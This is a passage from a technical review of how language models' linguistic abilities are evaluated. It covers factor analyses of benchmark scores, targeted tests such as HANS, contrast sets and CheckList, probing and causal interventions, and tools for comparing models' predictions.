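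Burnell and colleagues urge some caution, because 29 models is a small sample and the three factors fitted the correlations poorly. One standard measure of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method gave nearly the same three groups, which lends them some support. The language modelling factor may also partly reflect how the tests work, since BLiMP and the word-prediction tests use a model's probabilities directly, while most of the other tasks require it to give an answer.

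A factor analysis can find only abilities that its tests require, so without a test of conversation it cannot show that conversation is a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues note that HELM includes nothing like writing poetry, and that its tasks, although meant to cover a variety of abilities, may measure only three. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, and they think this may have inflated their general factor.

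It is also hard to guess from tests' names which ones correlate. Two of Ilić and Gignac's tests used items from the same set of elementary mathematics questions, yet they correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of the 66 correlations. European history and health correlated at 0.94. The mathematics tests were short, with 51 and 41 items, and short tests have more measurement error, which lowers correlations. But judging by the two tests' reliability, error alone would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.80. Performance on an untested aspect may therefore differ greatly from performance on the tested aspect with the most similar name.

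### How much of the factor is model size

Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking who holds which object after several swaps. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each subtask score from size alone and subtracted the prediction. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48, and a few of the correlations became slightly negative.

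An ordinary factor analysis of the original scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. Size accounted for 47% of the variation between models on that factor. More than half is therefore unrelated to size, which supports a weaker claim than Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion produced by size. Even after the correction, the subtasks correlated about as strongly as cognitive tests do in people, so something else must make some models better at most tasks, perhaps the amount or quality of their training text.

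Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that separates a language model's size from its five abilities, each of which depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The abilities affect scores through an S-shaped curve, because no score can rise above 100% or stay much below the guessing rate. The three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominates.

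The dominant factor seems to break up more because of the S-shaped curve than because of the treatment of size. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors took 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved the Akaike criterion, which rewards simple explanations, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The version without size did slightly better on measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations, one of which was 0.984 without size and 0.978 with it.

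Kearns then tested how well the abilities generalise to a subtask that had no part in estimating them. For each of the 19 subtasks in turn, the procedure was:

1. Estimate every model's abilities from the other 18 subtasks.
2. Learn how those abilities relate to the missing subtask, using the models in the bottom 80% on it.
3. Predict the scores of the top 20%.

The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a version of Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one subtask, which asks when someone could have gone somewhere given their schedule. Both methods predicted far better than size alone, so a model's results on other tasks carry information that its size doesn't. This part of Kearns's evidence favours the defenders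 of incomplete suites.

How much it favours them depends on the missing task. The structured model's error was only 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins, but 5.9 for the schedule puzzles. The penguin task closely resembles another in the collection, a set of questions about coloured objects, and the two have a correlation of 0.93. A suite can safely omit an aspect that closely resembles one it tests, but someone has to test a reasonable number of models on both to know that they are so similar.

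### Word prediction and syntax

Perplexity is in one sense the broadest test, because every phenomenon in a text affects it. If a single ability accounted for all language performance, models with better perplexity should also do better on syntax. Hu and colleagues compared perplexity with syntax scores for the models they had trained on news and found no simple relationship, especially among models trained on the same amount of text.

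On the largest training set in one comparison, an LSTM predicted words better than a recurrent neural network grammar, a model trained on sentences together with their parse trees (perplexity 57 versus 70; lower is better). But over all the training sets, the grammar model scored clearly higher on syntax. The perplexity of a simple model that looks only at the previous four words fell from 240 to 106 as its training text grew, but its syntax score never rose appreciably above chance.

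GPT-2, when trained on the two larger sets, had the best perplexity and the best syntax scores of the models trained on news. But its vocabulary of word pieces came from a version of GPT-2 trained on far more text. When Hu and colleagues replaced the word pieces with whole words, its perplexity remained good but its syntax scores fell sharply, a result they describe as preliminary.

Syntax does not behave as a single ability in Hu and colleagues' results either. The type of network made a substantial difference on most of SyntaxGym's groups of tests, but very little on licensing, which concerns where words like "any" and "herself" can appear. Hu and colleagues suggest that licensing draws on a distinct process inside the models.

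These findings seem to conflict with those of Burnell and colleagues, whose analysis grouped BLiMP with word prediction. The likely reason is that the models in the two studies varied in different ways. Hu and colleagues changed the network design but kept the training text the same, and grammar scores did not closely follow word prediction. Most collections of public models vary widely in size and training text, and larger models and more text tend to raise every score. The correlation between two scores therefore depends on which models the researchers include.

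### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that factors are hard to interpret and depend too much on the models and benchmarks in the table. They instead start from a list of abilities, drawn partly from psychology, and rate how much of each ability a question requires. Their 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", cover 11 cognitive abilities, five areas of knowledge, and two other features that make a question harder, its unusualness and its length.

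In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may rate 4 on a scale for understanding other minds and 0 on one for quantitative reasoning. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written rules for each scale. They then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's level on every scale from its successes and failures.

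Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would predict that the model fails, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would miss this, since the model's average level is higher than the average level required. In practice, Zhou and colleagues train a statistical predictor on the ratings. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that use the text alone, and its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

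This comes closer than factor analysis to predicting performance on untested aspects, because it only requires rating the new task's questions, without first running other models on them. But the prediction can only be as detailed as the scales. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose small subsets of test items, lists 16 of the abilities and knowledge areas, and only two of those, verbal comprehension and verbal expression, are specifically about language.

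Double negation, ellipsis and reflexive pronouns would presumably all fall under verbal comprehension. If so, equally demanding questions about them would get the same ratings, although a model can master one of these phenomena and fail another, as Llama-3 70B's uneven BLiMP scores showed. Users can add scales, but then they have to decide which aspects of language deserve one, as the designers of any suite do.

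### From many models to one

Even a strong correlation across models leaves room for large errors about one of them. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor left about 34% of the variation in a typical test unexplained, and scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points. A prediction from the factor alone would therefore have a typical error of

20 × √0.34 ≈ 12 points

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the prediction would miss by more than 23 points for about one model in 20. Over many untested aspects, independent errors would partly cancel, so an estimate of the model's overall level would be more accurate. But a publisher who needs correct pronouns would still face the full error in the prediction for pronouns.

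Models trained in a new way are a bigger problem. Burnell and colleagues' sample includes GPT-3 models and InstructGPT models of the same sizes, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. The table shows their values on the three factors, where 0 is the average of the 29 models and 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
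|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| InstructGPT Ada | −2.02 | −4.00 | −0.54 |
| GPT-3 Curie | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.44 |
| InstructGPT Curie | −0.19 | −0.99 | −0.49 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| InstructGPT Davinci 003 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |

For the smallest model, the extra training coincided with a collapse in language modelling and almost no change in the other two. For the largest, reasoning rose sharply. Someone who had studied only the GPT-3 models, whose scores rise together, could not have predicted either result. Across all 29 models, instruction training correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning. The language modelling factor consists mostly of predicting ordinary text, which developers had stopped training these models to do, so the drop doesn't have to mean that the models forgot their grammar. But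 it does mean that a grammar test scored by probabilities could be a misleading guide to how such a model reasons. Partly for this reason, Ruan and colleagues analysed instruction-trained models separately from base models.

Statistics about a population are most useful when the population is stable and the sample represents it. Kearns doubts that language models meet either condition. Models change much faster than people do, and companies may release only the ones that do well in their own tests. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's 4,395 models closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agent abilities that newer models were gaining. A factor estimated from those benchmarks cannot include the new abilities.

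Models' scores on different phenomena rise together partly because developers have usually given better models more parameters and more text of every kind. But a small change to the training text can greatly raise a model's score on a single construction, as Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment showed. Training a model on the phenomena in a popular suite could therefore raise its scores there without a similar gain on the rest of the language. The correlations from earlier models would then make the suite look more informative than it is.

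## Tests and internal analyses aimed at one phenomenon

Correlations between scores cannot show how a model arrives at its answers, but a targeted test can check whether it relies on a suspected shortcut. The researcher states the shortcut as a rule precise enough to predict the model's answers, then writes some items on which the rule gives the right answer and others on which it gives the wrong one. A model with the real ability should do about equally well on both kinds, while a model that relies on the shortcut will do well only on the first.

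### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this method on MNLI, the largest entailment task in GLUE. They suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It fails for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which reuses the premise's words but reverses who paid whom.

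MNLI's training data encourage this shortcut. Among the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 fit the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut about negation, which leaves only 128 pairs as clear evidence against the first.

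McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around this rule and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | What it assumes a premise entails | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
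| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

For each shortcut, they wrote five templates on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the nouns are swapped, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." When an item depended on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training set.

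BERT, after training on MNLI, scored 84% on that task's own test set. Its results on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, were very different:

| Shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six separate figures show that BERT almost always answered "entailment", whereas their plain average of about 55% would suggest that it was guessing. Three older models also nearly always answered "entailment", and scored 11% or less on every part where the shortcuts mislead. The hand-written rules that solve most of BLiMP show only what a model could exploit, while these results are evidence that models do use shortcuts, because their errors follow the pattern expected from them.

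People found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, but they scored about the same where entailment was the right answer (75%) as where it wasn't (77%), so they were not using the shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs (about 8% of MNLI's size) of the same kinds as those in HANS. The retrained model got almost every pair right in all six parts of HANS, while its score on MNLI's test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The standard test therefore could not distinguish a model that relied on the shortcuts from one that had stopped using them on these sentences.

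BERT had not necessarily learned the correct rules from the extra training data. When that data left out some templates, BERT still handled some of them well, including all the pairs that swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators"). But it did badly on passives. When the extra data included only passives that entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passives that don't, and vice versa. In each case, it had apparently learned a new shortcut about passive sentences.

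### How later models do

BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that it scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. The paper introduces a method that finds candidate shortcuts automatically, and training against them raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%. That is barely above chance, and it is an average over training runs whose results varied widely.

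Larger language models are less easily misled. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several on 3,000 pairs for each HANS shortcut and on a balanced sample from MNLI. They gave the models instructions but no worked examples. The table shows some of their results beside BERT's.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
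|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 and BERT have almost the same MNLI score, but GPT-4 shows no sign of using the lexical overlap shortcut. On subsequence items, however, it scored 22 points lower when the shortcut gives the wrong answer than when it gives the right one. Some of these items also mislead people. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the misleading constituent items from 80% to 94% but lowered it on the misleading subsequence items from 73.5% to 61.3%.

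Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower a model's score on HANS. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models did poorly with no examples and much better with even one. But Yuan and colleagues found that three examples from MNLI made LLaMA2-Chat-70B answer "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, and it scored less than 4% on items where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcuts usually work in MNLI, which may explain the difference.

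For newer models, the most direct evidence comes from a different targeted test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from entailment items, which often leaves a human reader unable to answer. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

Seven large language models that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. On ANLI, a later dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same models kept only 14% to 29%.

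The two obvious explanations were that the models might have been trained on MNLI's items or that the remaining words might reveal the answers. For instance, many of MNLI's contradictions contain words like "not" or "never". To distinguish between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known verbal cues.

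All eight models in the experiment kept more of their accuracy on the new MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. OLMo 3 32B, for example, fell from 99.4% to about 83% on the MNLI-style items and from 98.0% to about 70% on the others. If memory explained the results on MNLI, the new items in its style should have had no advantage. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and similar words, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way.

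The models did not need the cues, however. With no words missing, they scored 93% to 98% on the items without cues. A model can therefore use a shortcut where one exists and still draw the right inference where none does, so evidence that it uses a shortcut does not show that it lacks the ability. HANS gives stronger evidence against BERT because the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers on its items. The new dataset is small, and a single volunteer checked most of its items. The items without cues also have longer hypotheses, which may account for part of the difference.

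### Contrast sets

HANS uses artificial sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead start with the items in an existing test set and have experts make small edits that usually change the right answer. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks. If an expert replaces it with "with great urgency", the new phrase describes the demanding. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right.

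Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and chose a strong model of the time for each. In the last column, a set counts as correct only if the model got the original item and all its edits right.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
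| DROP | Answer questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Decide what a phrase like "with great urgency" belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows why consistency is worth measuring. If the parser's errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30% of the time. It did so only 17.3% of the time, so it was less likely to be right on one version when it was right on the other. Gardner and colleagues explain that it had a fixed preference for "demanded" or for "talks" and mostly ignored the phrase after "with". The same type of parser scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, where ambiguities like this one affect only a small part of the score.

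People who had not written the edits did almost as well on the edited items as on the originals for three of the four datasets checked, and lost 6.8 points on the fourth, so the edited items were not simply harder. The editors worked without looking at a model's answers, except perhaps on a few early items, so the edits did not target one model's weaknesses.

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so one person could edit 1,000 items in about a week. Before editing, the experts are supposed to list the phenomena that characterise the task, so each contrast set depends on its own small list. Nobody can write every possible edit of an item either. Gardner and colleagues accept that their sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model has the wrong rule but cannot confirm that it has the right one.

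### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a practice from software engineers, who test each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (such as synonyms), robustness to typing errors, named entities, fairness, time, negation, coreference, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test:

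- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model should not call negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

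Users fill the grid using templates, each of which can produce hundreds of sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues used the grid to test models that had already done well on GLUE's tasks. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review items containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and three commercial sentiment services failed at least 90% of them. On the Quora questions, where BERT was more accurate than people, it treated pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as the same question 98% of the time.

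Some failures reflect how the test was designed. BERT failed 98.4% of items such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be labelled neutral, but its training data contained only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting uncertain answers as neutral, but little in BERT's training would have led it to give such answers.

CheckList is a list of aspects of language understanding, and Ribeiro and colleagues call it "not exhaustive". They also measured how useful an incomplete list can be by asking 18 people with experience in language processing, split into three equal groups, to test BERT on the Quora task for two hours.

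| What the group received | Tests written | Capabilities tested | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| The list of capabilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| The list and the template tools | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list alone. With only six people in each group, the exact averages are uncertain, but the difference between having a list and having none is large. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services found many faults it had not known about. The team also proposed capabilities missing from the list, such as handling whole paragraphs and recognising that "There was no air conditioning" is a complaint.

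### Probing

Behavioural tests examine a model's answers. Researchers can also study how the model represents a sentence internally, most often by *probing*. For example, they record the model's activations, the rows of numbers inside the network, for many sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

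A probe may learn a distinction from its training examples rather than detect it in the language model's representations. Researchers therefore also test the probe on a *control task*, in which it has to learn arbitrary labels. If it is almost as accurate on that task, its success is weak evidence that the model represents the distinction.

The more serious weakness is that the model may never use the information a probe finds. In earlier work, a name recogniser trained on BERT's activations scored 96.7%. Yet when Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in only one of two matching Quora questions, so that the questions were no longer about the same person, BERT still classified them as duplicates 35% of the time.

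McCoy and colleagues ran into the same problem with HANS. Another researcher had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. Yet BERT scored 0% on entailment items that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had the relevant knowledge but that MNLI's training data did too little to teach it to apply that knowledge to entailment.

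### Changing an internal state

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turns SyntaxGym's items into a benchmark for such interventions. Each experiment needs two grammatical sentence openings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are".

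The researchers run the model on both beginnings and copy one feature of its internal state from the second run, called the source, into the first, called the base. They assume that the feature corresponds to a direction **a** in the space of activations. If **b** is the state in the base run, **s** the state in the source run, and **a** has length 1, the new state is

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

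In a toy model with two activations, let **b** = (3, 4), **s** = (−1, 2) and **a** = (0.6, 0.8). Then **b**·**a** = 5 and **s**·**a** = 1, so the new state is (3, 4) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). Its value along **a** is now 1, as in the source, and the part of the state at right angles to **a** is unchanged.

If the model uses this direction to track number, it should now assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The author near the senators". Arora and colleagues measure the change with a log odds-ratio, which is 0 when the intervention has no effect. If "is" was 10 times as likely as "are" before the intervention, and "are" is 4 times as likely as "is" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 40, and the log odds-ratio is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7.

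They turned 28 SyntaxGym tests into templates that generate many such pairs, and added one new task. They left out SyntaxGym's two tests of center embedding because these offered no suitable pairs of grammatical sentences, and reduced six tests of reflexive pronouns to three. The researchers used models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared seven ways of finding the direction **a**. The table gives the results of five for the largest model, averaged over tasks.

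| Method | How it finds the direction | Effect | Effect beyond the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | Adjusts the direction until the swap makes the model predict the other word | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of sentence | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average state for one kind from that for the other | 2.91 | 2.85 |
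| Principal component analysis | Takes the direction in which the states vary most | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | Picks one at random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect, but part of that effect came from its power to force an output. In the control task (last column), the method had to make the model produce the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" in place of the grammatical ones, and it could do much of this too. It even found effects in an untrained model. After the correction for the control task, the linear probe did better, which means that the directions found by probes often do influence the model's predictions, though it takes an intervention to establish this in each case.

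Arora and colleagues also used the method to study how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned two phenomena. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" allows "any" to come next. In the finished model, the information about "no" passed through "that" and "has" to "landed", where the model used it to predict the next word. After 1,000 steps of training, the information went almost directly to the end of the sentence. It passed through "has" by step 2,000 and also through "that" by step 3,000. A SyntaxGym score would show that the model had become better at handling "any", but not how it did so.

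### German articles

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, looked inside models for evidence of a rule for choosing among the six singular forms of "the" in German. The choice depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
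| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Language models nearly always choose the correct German article. They might work out the noun's gender and case, or remember which article usually appears with which words. The table of articles helps to separate these explanations because one form can have several functions. "Der" is the masculine article for a subject ("Der Mann schläft", the man is sleeping) but the feminine article for an indirect object ("Ich helfe der Frau", I am helping the woman).

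The researchers hid an article in a sentence and calculated how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a different article more likely. They used many such calculations to learn one direction of change for each swap, such as between masculine "der" and feminine "die" for subjects. Their procedure also discouraged any change for the other combinations of gender and case. They then applied this change to the model and checked which articles it predicted for every combination.

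If a model had a distinct rule for each combination, a change aimed at one should have had little effect on the others. Drechsel and colleagues studied six models and found that the changes often affected unrelated combinations, and that changes for different swaps relied on many of the same parameters. They conclude that the models depend at least partly on memorised associations.

The result is weaker evidence against rules in general, because a model could work out gender and case by rule and pick the word in a separate step. Altering its preference for "der" in that second step would affect every combination that uses "der". The models were also fairly small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters. Models that processed text only left to right needed an extra component, because the article comes before the noun that determines it.

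### What a targeted result adds to a score

Tests and analyses aimed at one phenomenon can explain a score that a suite only reports. BERT scored 84% on MNLI both before and after the extra training, and only HANS showed that its way of answering had changed. These methods can also refute a claim that a model has mastered a phenomenon by finding a genuine, repeatable failure, often with only a few hundred items.

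Success on a targeted test is harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher sees a high MNLI score and assigns a 40% probability to real understanding, 40% to the word-overlap shortcut and 20% to some shortcut that nobody has named. The model then passes HANS, which rules out word overlap. If a pass was equally likely under the other two explanations, the probability of understanding rises to 67%, and that of an unnamed shortcut rises to 33%. To reduce that 33%, somebody has to guess what the shortcut might be. Automatic searches like the one in *UNMASK* help, but they can find only the kinds of pattern that their designers allow for.

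Each test is also narrow. HANS devotes 30,000 items to three related shortcuts in one of GLUE's nine tasks, and the German study covers one small set of words. Internal analysis can cover less than the suite it starts from, as CausalGym did when it dropped center embedding. Researchers can add every new test to a suite, and CheckList's users found more faults because they had a list to work from. But the Microsoft team extended that list within an afternoon, and the method has no criterion for when the list is complete.

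## Comparing models without a list of phenomena

HANS began with one suspected shortcut, and CheckList with a grid of ten capabilities. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, by comparing two models on a large amount of material, finding where the models differ most, and only then trying to name what those places have in common.

### Searching a body of text

Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *LMDIFF*, built a tool that shows how well each of two language models predicts every word of a text. They note that benchmarks such as GLUE compare models by performance numbers, and that existing tools gave little help to anyone who wanted to see how two models differ on a particular task or document. LMdiff works in five steps:

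1. The user chooses two models and a collection of texts. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their predictions do not line up.
2. Both models process every text. For each token, the tool stores the probability that each model gave it and its rank among all the tokens the model could have predicted there. The most probable token has rank 1.
3. The tool calculates how far apart the models are on each text, for example from the average or the largest difference in rank.
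4. It lists the 50 texts with the largest differences on each measure.
5. The user opens one of these texts, sees each token coloured by which model predicted it better, and can look up both models' top predictions.

One of the measures counts every rank beyond 50 as 50. A token that one model ranks 5,000th and the other 9,000th then contributes nothing, since both models gave it a low probability, while ranks of 1 and 5 still differ by 4.

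In one case study, Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to reproduce GPT-2's output. The texts were 12,102 common-sense questions, each followed by its correct answer. GPT-2 commonly ranked the answer one to five places higher. In one of the most extreme cases, it ranked the answer third and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th. An accuracy score would count this as one more wrong answer, but researchers who look at the extreme cases can ask whether the facts that DistilGPT-2 lost have anything in common.

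Some large differences between models have nothing to do with language. When Strobelt and colleagues used LMdiff to compare GPT-2 with a version trained further on scientific papers, the top-ranked biomedical texts were strings of garbled characters, which GPT-2 happened to predict better. They say that LMdiff produces hypotheses, and that only a statistical analysis can show which model is better at a task.

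### From a difference to a test

Suppose that models A and B have the same average score on a grammar suite and the same average surprisal over a sample of 1,010 words. At ten of these words, B's surprisal is 5 bits higher than A's, and at each of the other 1,000 it is 0.05 bits lower. The differences cancel out, because

10 × 5 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 0

A search for the largest differences finds the ten words immediately. Each is the second "the" in a sentence like "The longer she waited, the angrier she got". Linguists call this pattern the comparative correlative, and the imaginary suite has no test for it.

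A difference of 5 bits means B gives the word 1/32 of the probability that A does. B may not have learned that the first half of the sentence calls for the second, or it may have learned the pattern but give it a lower probability. A test in SyntaxGym's format can separate these explanations. If B has learned the pattern, each ending should have lower surprisal after the opening that goes with it. The surprisals below are invented and cover the whole ending.

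| Opening | Ending | Acceptable? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer she waited, | the angrier she got | Yes | 12 | 17 |
| When she waited longer, | the angrier she got | No | 25 | 24 |
| When she waited longer, | she got angrier | Yes | 11 | 11 |
| The longer she waited, | she got angrier | No | 21 | 20 |

Both models pass, since 12 < 25 and 11 < 21 for A, and 17 < 24 and 11 < 20 for B. B gives the construction a lower probability than A does but still connects its two halves. If B's surprisal for "the angrier she got" had been about 24 after both openings, the same ten words would have revealed a real gap in its grammar. The suite's designers could then have added the test, even though nobody had thought of the construction beforehand.

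### Sampling a space of texts

LMdiff can find a difference only if the chosen texts reveal it. In *Model-diff*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that benchmarks cover only the kinds of input their designers foresaw. They instead define a huge space of possible texts and estimate how many of them two models disagree about.

For each model, the space consists of all sequences of a given length whose average surprisal falls within a chosen range. The range has a lower limit because the least surprising sequences are repetitive strings like "the, the, the, the". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹⁷ possible sequences of 25 tokens, and nobody could check them all. Liu and colleagues draw a sample from model A's space, measure

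D = (A's average surprisal) − (B's average surprisal)

for each text, and count how many texts fall at each value of D. They then do the same with B's space.

If the model generates the sample, probable texts will appear more often than improbable ones. Suppose 100 texts have low surprisal and 800 have higher surprisal, and each of the 100 is 8 times as probable as each of the 800. The sample will contain about equal numbers from both groups, since 100 × 8 = 800 × 1. If the models disagree mostly about the 800, the sample will understate their disagreement.

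Reweighting corrects this by dividing the number of draws at each level by how strongly the sampler favours texts there. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 come from each level, so the corrected counts are 500/8 = 62.5 and 500/1 = 500, which restores the true ratio of 1 to 8. Liu and colleagues then choose levels in proportion to the corrected counts, pick texts at random within each level, and run them through both models.

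The two samples also need a common scale. In an example from the paper, model A's space has 5 texts and B's has 6, and they share 4. A researcher who doesn't know these numbers draws 100 times from A's space and finds that 80 of the draws also lie in B's. Of 300 draws from B's space, 200 also lie in A's. The 80 and the 200 represent the same four shared texts, so the researcher divides each sample's size by its number of shared draws. The results, 100/80 = 1.25 and 300/200 = 1.5, are in the correct ratio of 5 to 6.

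To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained two small models to write eight digits whose sum is a multiple of 30. Only 100 million eight-digit sequences exist, few enough to count in full. The table compares the sampled result with the full count, then gives results for real language models. Each number is relative to the first in its row.

| Models (first and second) | First model's texts that the second finds more surprising | First model's texts that the second finds less surprising | Second model's texts that the first finds less surprising | Second model's texts that the first finds more surprising |
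|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large digit models, sampled | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Small and large digit models, full count | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The sampled counts agreed closely with the full counts, but plain sampling gave a different distribution. For the real models, almost every text from one model's space has higher surprisal under the other. At 100 tokens, GPT-2 medium's space is about 30 times as large as GPT-2 small's.

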